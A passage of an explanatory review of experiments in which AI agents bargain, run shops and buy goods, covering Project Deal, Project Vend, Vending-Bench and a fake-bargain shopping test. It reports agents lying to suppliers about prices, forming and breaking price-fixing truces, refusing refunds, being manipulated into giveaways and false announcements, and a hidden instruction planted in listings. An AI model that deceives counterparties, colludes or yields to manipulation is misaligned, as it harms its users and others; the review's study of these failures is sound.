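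Most of the failures came from two models that don't reason at length before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). Gemini-2.5-Flash, which can reason at length, failed 2.9% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were also the oldest models, so their age could be the cause instead. The failures were mostly failures to value the goods, which is the part of bargaining most like a test question, so it isn't surprising that better models avoid them.

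Capability had a less clear effect on how the two sides divided the gains. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker is a more reliable predictor of who takes the gains than its capability is.

They also paired different models, with each playing both roles. In the last column I averaged each model's results across the two roles, which removes any advantage of being the buyer.

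| Pairing | Share of the first model as buyer | As seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini | 52% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro against GPT-5.2 | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Pro against Qwen3-Max | 79% | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 against Qwen3-Max | 66% | 41% | 54% |

Of OpenAI's models, the stronger one got the larger share of the gains, both as buyer and as seller. But flagship models from different companies also differed, by about as much as GPT-5.2 and the smaller OpenAI model did. Qwen3-Max conceded a particularly large share as a seller, keeping only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other two flagships.

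These results don't fully separate the effect of a model's maker from the effect of its capability. A flagship is only the best model in its company's range, so Gemini-3-Pro may have beaten Qwen3-Max because it was more capable. A single average for each maker also hides wide variation, since buyers' shares ranged from 53% to 91% across Alibaba's models. The results do show that a model can be nearly perfect at finding efficient deals and still give most of the gains away.

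The split depended more on how quickly the deal lost value for each agent with every extra round than on the agents' makers or capability. The instructions told both agents these rates. When flagship models from different makers bargained, buyers took 81% of the gains if the deal lost value much faster for the seller, and 46% if it lost value much faster for the buyer. Game theory predicts 91% and 13%. The agents therefore used their bargaining power, but stayed closer to an even split than the theory predicts.

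### Real goods in Project Deal

Most of these experiments used imaginary goods, but *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real ones. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Agents then posted items on an office messaging system and bargained with each other without consulting the employees.

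The company ran four copies of the market at once, but only one counted. In two copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The copy that counted produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38 and Opus sold the same bike to the same person for $65.

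Chance alone would produce price differences this large only 3% and 1.5% of the time. But the comparison covers only completed sales, so part of the difference may come from Opus agents finding keener buyers rather than bargaining better. Anthropic sells both models and charges more for the stronger one, so independent confirmation would be useful.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, users rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This sample is too small to rule out a real preference, because even if two thirds of all users preferred Opus, a sample of 28 would show it clearly only about a third of the time. People might not notice a weaker agent because they can't compare results. Someone who sells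 a bike for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that was because they had asked for higher prices in the interviews. This is weak evidence that instructions don't matter, because people chose their own instructions and the sample was small.

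### Winning by strategy

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which five models bargained over the prices of goods such as those on Craigslist. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller always named a price first.

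| Model | Share of gains as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Deals closed as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | Not compared here |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% |

o3 got the largest share and also closed the most deals, though a tough negotiator might be expected to lose more of them. As a seller, it opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to close. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and it got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

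In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal. As a buyer, o3 got GPT-4.1 to sell below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. As a seller, o3 never sold below its minimum. This is closer to street smarts than anything in the other experiments, because one agent got another to break a limit it had been told to keep.

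Bergemann and colleagues credit these results to strategy rather than model size. They advised every agent to open with ambitious offers and concede gradually, so o3 may have been better at carrying out a given strategy than at thinking of one. They also trained two small Qwen3 models on records of negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 had the opposite effect. Training can evidently change how a model bargains without making it larger, but it is hard to teach a model both to hold out for a larger share and to close deals.

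### Creating value and claiming it

Most of the disagreement about stronger models disappears if creating value is separated from claiming it. Liang and Xu's results suggest that stronger models create more value, mainly by choosing better quantities and avoiding failed or loss-making deals. Opus's extra deals in Project Deal probably created value too, although one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Shah and colleagues' house sale had a fixed $10,000 to divide, so models could differ in the value they created only through how often their deals failed.

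Stronger models also seem to claim more when the opponent is a weaker model from the same maker. Opus did so against Haiku, and GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini. In the tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro got a larger share than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. Capability predicts results less well when the models come from different makers, and a model's habits, such as how high it opens and how fast it concedes, can matter as much.

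This differs from the findings on people, whose mental ability helped them create value but hardly helped them claim it. One likely reason is range restriction, since the business students differed far less in ability than the models do. Another is that a company may train its larger and smaller models in similar ways, so they differ mostly in capability, whereas students also differ in ambition, nerve and experience.

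### Warm and dominant agents

An agent's manner also depends on its instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions and chance. The first published results cover about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu give a later total of 182,812, with instructions written by 286 people.

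The researchers had another model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in negotiations with several issues, such as a lease or a job contract. In completed deals, however, warm agents got less for themselves and dominant agents got more.

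Suppose a warm agent closes 90% of its deals and gets 45% of the gains in each, while a cold one closes 70% and gets 55%. The warm agent averages about 41% of the possible gains and the cold one about 39%. If the cold agent could close 80%, it would average 44%, more than the warm one. Warmth therefore raises an agent's average only if enough deals would fail without it, and o3's tournament results show that a demanding agent doesn't necessarily lose many deals.

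These findings resemble those on agreeable human negotiators. They also suggest that instructions can matter more than Project Deal implied. The competitors could test and revise their instructions for days, while Anthropic's employees gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes.

### Comparisons with human negotiators

Few experiments compare AI agents directly with people. Shah and colleagues had AI models negotiate a house sale that other researchers had already run with pairs of people. The people settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the buyer's and seller's valuations, while all four models favoured the buyer. People also adjusted their offers more sensibly as the talks went on, and were much more likely to ask questions and listen. The model o4-mini made up an alternative deal to strengthen its position 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

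Two poor negotiators can easily meet in the middle, so an even split doesn't prove skill. To find out whether people or agents bargain better, we need to have them negotiate with each other. In a separate part of their competition, Vaccaro and colleagues had 259 people take part in 1,550 negotiations with the agents, but this was too little data to rank the agents reliably. People's and AI agents' ratings of how a negotiation had felt were correlated (r = 0.54), so an agent that seems pleasant to other agents will often seem pleasant to people too, but these ratings don't measure who gets the better price.

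A more specialised system has done well by that standard. According to Bergemann and colleagues, Green and Plunkett trained neural networks in 2022 on past bargaining on eBay. As buyers, the networks did better than people by making lower opening offers and bargaining for longer. They learned from a large record of which offers sellers had accepted, far more feedback than a car buyer gets.

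## AI agents facing people and rivals who try to exploit them

Most agents in the bargaining experiments faced opponents that only wanted a better price. An agent that deals with the public will also meet people who lie to it, flatter it or claim authority they don't have. Suppose an agent buys the seven-year-old hatchback for its user, and the gearbox fails a week later. The agent may have been unable to see that the seller's story didn't make sense. It may have seen this and bought the car anyway, because its training made it inclined to go along with people. Or it may have had no way to check the seller's claims. A more capable model should help with the first problem, and new instructions or training with the second. In the third case, the agent needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a mechanic's inspection of the car.

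### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system.

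The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into issuing discount codes, and other customers then used those discounts to argue down prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, and others then wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without finding out what they cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

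Some of the failures involved no trickery. When one customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. This looks more like poor business sense than gullibility.

The discounts are harder to blame on a lack of ability, because Claudius could evidently follow the argument against them. An employee pointed out that 99% of the customers worked for Anthropic, so a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense. Claudius agreed and later announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have gone back to them because it was too willing to please, or because the decision was no longer in the text it was working from. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it depended on notes, and Anthropic reports that memory was a substantial problem.

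Claudius did refuse requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but they had not trained this one to refuse requests for discounts.

### Better at honest trade

Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The shop did much better with customers who dealt honestly. It opened branches in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

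One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, it had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item in the stock system and collect payment before ordering. If these changes caused the improvement, many of the earlier losses came from not checking costs rather than from being unable to work out a price. But Anthropic changed the model at the same time, which could also explain the improvement. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts, though by then employees had begun to tire of asking for them.

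Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But when Claudius asked permission to be lenient with a customer, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each cost the shop the item's full price.

Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, but a second approver helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first.

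### The vote count and the forged documents

The agents remained easy to fool with false claims. When the staff voted on a name for the new manager, one employee said, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name, and Claudius believed them. After the name changed again, Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control.

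Claudius could have tried to verify this claim by asking the supposed voters on the messaging system. The new procedures required it to check prices, but not vote counts.

Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The law is a well-known oddity, so it was probably in the model's training data. If so, the model failed to connect the law to the proposal, and people often fail to transfer knowledge for the same reason.

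Anthropic then handed both versions of the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern wrote there that December that the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt after giving away a PlayStation and buying a live fish. When Cash arrived to restore order, the journalists used forged company documents to persuade it that the board had suspended its powers. This failure may owe much to a lack of means, since an agent that gets its orders as text may have no independent way to tell a real document from a forged one. A human manager could have telephoned a member of the board.

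Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This is plausible, because assistants learn to satisfy the person they are talking to, and the shop's owner, who bears the loss, isn't part of the conversation. But neither phase tested this explanation by comparing two versions of the same model that differed only in this training, as a test would require.

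Any shopkeeper would have struggled with so many customers competing to trick them, because the shop would lose money if even one succeeded.

### A year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a business in which some suppliers try to cheat the agent. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates prices by email, stocks the machine and deals with complaints. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the agent is unable to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

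Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or promise one thing and deliver another, and even honest ones try to get as much as they can. Reliable suppliers can also go out of business. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 finished with about $1,500 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon blamed GPT-5.1's poor result on too much trust in suppliers. In one case the model paid a supplier before settling what it was ordering, and the supplier turned out to have closed down. It also paid $2.40 a can for soda, though it could have asked other suppliers for quotes.

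OpenAI's later models have done much better, with GPT-5.5 averaging $7,524 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515. The balance also reflects skills such as choosing stock, so it only partly measures resistance to cheating. But Andon says the best models get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. That protects an agent even if it can't tell who is lying, because a dishonest quote does no harm when the agent buys from someone cheaper.

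### When the agent does the deceiving

The Claude models aren't generous in Vending-Bench, so training to be helpful doesn't always make a model a pushover. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes models inventing evidence to get lower prices. Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

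In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Claude then falsely told a competing simulated supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier accepted the claim without evidence and matched the price.

| Model | Average balance, solo test | Conduct in solo or competitive runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
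| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

The model that earned the most was also the honest one, so an agent doesn't have to cheat to do well here. A model's disposition can also change separately from its ability, since scores have generally risen across releases while conduct has moved back and forth. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier misconduct.

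This counts against a simple version of Anthropic's explanation but doesn't refute it. The office shop used older models, and its customers were real people chatting with it. The simulation also puts more emphasis on the final balance. Testing the same model in both settings would show how much of the difference comes from the setting.

### Eleven broken truces

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

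The agents made truces not to undercut each other's prices and then broke some of them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements. The agents could report each other to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

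Several reports confuse the scores. Andon's figures show that Opus 5's $11,182 is its average from the solo test, but TechRepublic gives it as the model's result in the competitive test, while also saying that Sol won. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest balance, but TechFeed puts the Arena balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

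Opus 5 broke the most truces but didn't earn the most. It also saved little by ignoring customers who wanted refunds. It paid $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655, or about $109 a game. The $400 gap between their balances could easily be chance, since Andon gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's solo average.

An agent that agrees to more truces has more to break, so the number of broken truces doesn't show how often it breaks them. The number also measures how an agent treats its rivals, not whether it is gullible. To measure gullibility, researchers could count how often an agent made a new truce with a rival that had already cheated it, since a player who always forgives is easy to exploit in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

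### Persuading people

Simulated suppliers may be easy to influence, but AI systems can also persuade real people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These findings support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that machines can acquire abilities people associate with charisma.

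An AI system that is good at persuading people may still be easy to fool. Someone asking for a donation needs to find words that move the listener, whereas a shopkeeper has to doubt what customers say and sometimes refuse them. People can have one skill without the other, as with the manipulators who lied well but were no better than others at detecting lies.

In machines too, training may separate skill at persuading people from skill at deciding whom to believe. In a 2025 study with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and that the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make models less accurate. A model trained this way learns from whether people change their minds, so it gets no practice at deciding whom to believe. Testing whether a persuasive model can also resist customers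 would require having it run a shop like Anthropic's.

### A candle for six dollars

Many people will first rely on an agent's judgement when they let it shop for them. On 14 and 15 November 2026, Slobodan Manić, of the website No Hacks, had nine models buy Christmas presents from lists of ten invented products. He described the results in Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. In 3,240 of the trials, one listing was a fake bargain, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the others'. One fake candle cost $6, while the genuine ones cost $24 to $40.

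The models bought the fake in 37% of these trials, with about 360 trials per model. Manić doesn't give version numbers for the Claude models, but *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев*, a Russian news report, identifies two of them as Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

| Maker | Top model | Middle model | Fast, cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5: 0% | Claude Sonnet: 57% | Claude Haiku 5.5: 60% |
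| Google | Gemini 4 Argon: 16% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 50% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: 42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol: 22% | GPT-6.1 Terra: 48% | GPT-6 Luna: 39% |

Each company's best model did better than its other two, which suggests that capability helps. But the middle models bought the fake slightly more often than the cheap ones, so resistance didn't rise steadily with capability. Opus 5.5 also did much better than the other two companies' best models. Manić guesses that something in its training makes it look for such fakes.

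The agents could search the listings, ask the shopper a question or buy. They couldn't look up a shop's history or read reviews elsewhere, so they had no way to prove that a listing was false. But Opus 5.5 had the same tools and avoided the fake every time by choosing something else, so limited tools can't fully explain why the other models bought it.

The wording of the request made a large difference. Models bought the fake in 19% of trials when the shopper stated no preference, 40% when the shopper asked for "the very best" and 53% when the shopper asked for "the best value". The product information was the same each time, so many of the purchases depended on what the model was trying to achieve. Models that avoided the fake may not always have noticed it, since with no preference to satisfy they may have paid less attention to the price.

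Ratings probably mattered at least as much as price. When Manić removed the fake listing, the models chose the highest-rated listing 78% of the time and one with a genuinely lower price only 16% of the time. The fake had both the best rating and the lowest price, yet the models chose it less than half the time, and suspicion is a likely reason.

### Buying despite doubts

Models wrote that a deal looked suspicious in 315 trials, but still bought the fake in 137 of them (43%). Claude Sonnet, for example, wrote that the price of a fake air fryer "could be a trap, but nothing in the data points to that", then bought it. In the remaining trials, models bought the fake about 36% of the time, so voicing doubt didn't go with safer choices overall. The comparison is rough because some models don't show their reasoning.

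These models could have asked the shopper what to do, but they asked a question in only 10 of the 315 cases, each time about the size of some slippers. Similarly, Claudius agreed that staff discounts made no sense and then kept offering them. Here the model failed after noticing the problem, so better detection alone might not have prevented the failure.

However, buying something suspicious isn't always a mistake. Suppose a candle is worth $35 to the shopper and a genuine one costs $30, so buying it leaves her $5 better off. If the $6 candle has a chance p of arriving, buying that one leaves her 35p − 6 dollars better off on average. That is more than $5 whenever p is above about 31%, so even someone who thought the shop was probably a fraud could reasonably take the risk. The calculation changes if a fraudulent shop can also misuse her card details. An agent spending someone else's money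 should therefore ask before taking such a gamble.

In the same experiment, one listing on every shelf contained a hidden instruction for AI models to choose it. The models chose that listing in only 14 of the 6,156 trials, all with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. AI companies have spent years training models to ignore hidden instructions, but the fake bargain contained false information rather than an instruction. Resistance to one kind of manipulation didn't protect the models from another, just as Claudius refused dangerous requests but gave away tungsten.

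Manić's experiment has several limits. The shops were invented, and the models made no real purchases. He tested the models directly, while the companies' shopping apps may add checks. He used only six products and one kind of fake, so Opus 5.5, which had a perfect record, might still fall for a subtler one, such as a fake with a rating of 4.8 and a price 20% below the others'. He also didn't test people on the same task.

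MIT Media Lab researchers did compare agents with people. They varied the order, prices and ratings of products and added short promotional messages, and found that agents were much more easily swayed. Position also mattered in Manić's test, where models bought the fake 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time otherwise. Amine Allouah and colleagues (2025) found that newer agents had improved at simple choices with one clearly best option, but that position in the list still affected them. They also found that updating a model can greatly change which products it prefers, so a shopper can't assume that an agent's past record still applies.

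### Whether agents look for evidence

Even when evidence is available, an agent has to decide to look for it. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University in which eight models chose between packets of coffee. The models had to request each piece of information, such as the weight, separately. In some trials, each request cost a simulated $10. The researchers also varied whether the instructions clearly asked for the lowest price by weight.

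| Instructions | Found the lowest unit price, free checks | Found it, $10 per check |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

The models could compare the packets, since most did so when checking was free. They often didn't ask for the weight when the instructions were vague and checking cost money. A person would be right not to spend $10 finding out which packet of coffee is slightly cheaper, so 29% isn't necessarily a bad result. But the same cost had much less effect when the instructions were specific, so whether a model checks can depend heavily on how its user words the request.

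This resembles Stanovich's distinction between reasoning well when told to and noticing that a situation calls for it. It also fits the improvement in Anthropic's shop after Claudius's instructions required it to research prices.

A missing record can also be evidence. Fractl, a digital marketing agency, invented a company and put it among five real competitors in simulated search results. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* reports that six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94 to 100% of runs. None of the models had proof of fraud, but only Claude Fable 5 consistently left the company out on the ground that it couldn't verify it.

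AI chatbots also mention risky shopping sites in ordinary use. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* describes a study by Podqi, which sells protection against counterfeiting and so benefits from concern about the problem. Podqi examined 6,795 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and found that nearly 9% mentioned a risky website. Of those, 57% recommended the site and 9% warned against it. Podqi also counted inactive web addresses as risky, so many of these sites may not have been active frauds.

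### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers who want to find out why a particular model fails could start with Manić's shelves. Claude Haiku 5.5 bought the fake 60% of the time, but it may still be able to recognise one. They could show it the same ten listings and ask which is most likely to be fraudulent. If it can't tell, it lacks the ability to spot fakes, but if it usually picks the $6 candle, the fault must lie in how it acts when shopping.

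The researcher could then send the agent shopping again, changing one thing at a time. In one version, the researcher would add to the instructions that some sellers are dishonest and that the agent should ask the user if in doubt. If that addition alone brought purchases of the fake close to zero, the agent already had the ability and enough information, and only its disposition needed to change. In another version, the instructions would stay the same, but the agent could look up how long each shop had existed. A large improvement would mean that the agent had lacked evidence and would use it when available. If the agent never looked anything up, or read that the shop had opened last week and bought the candle anyway, better tools wouldn't be enough.

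The shelves would also need some genuine bargains, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by rejecting everything cheap.
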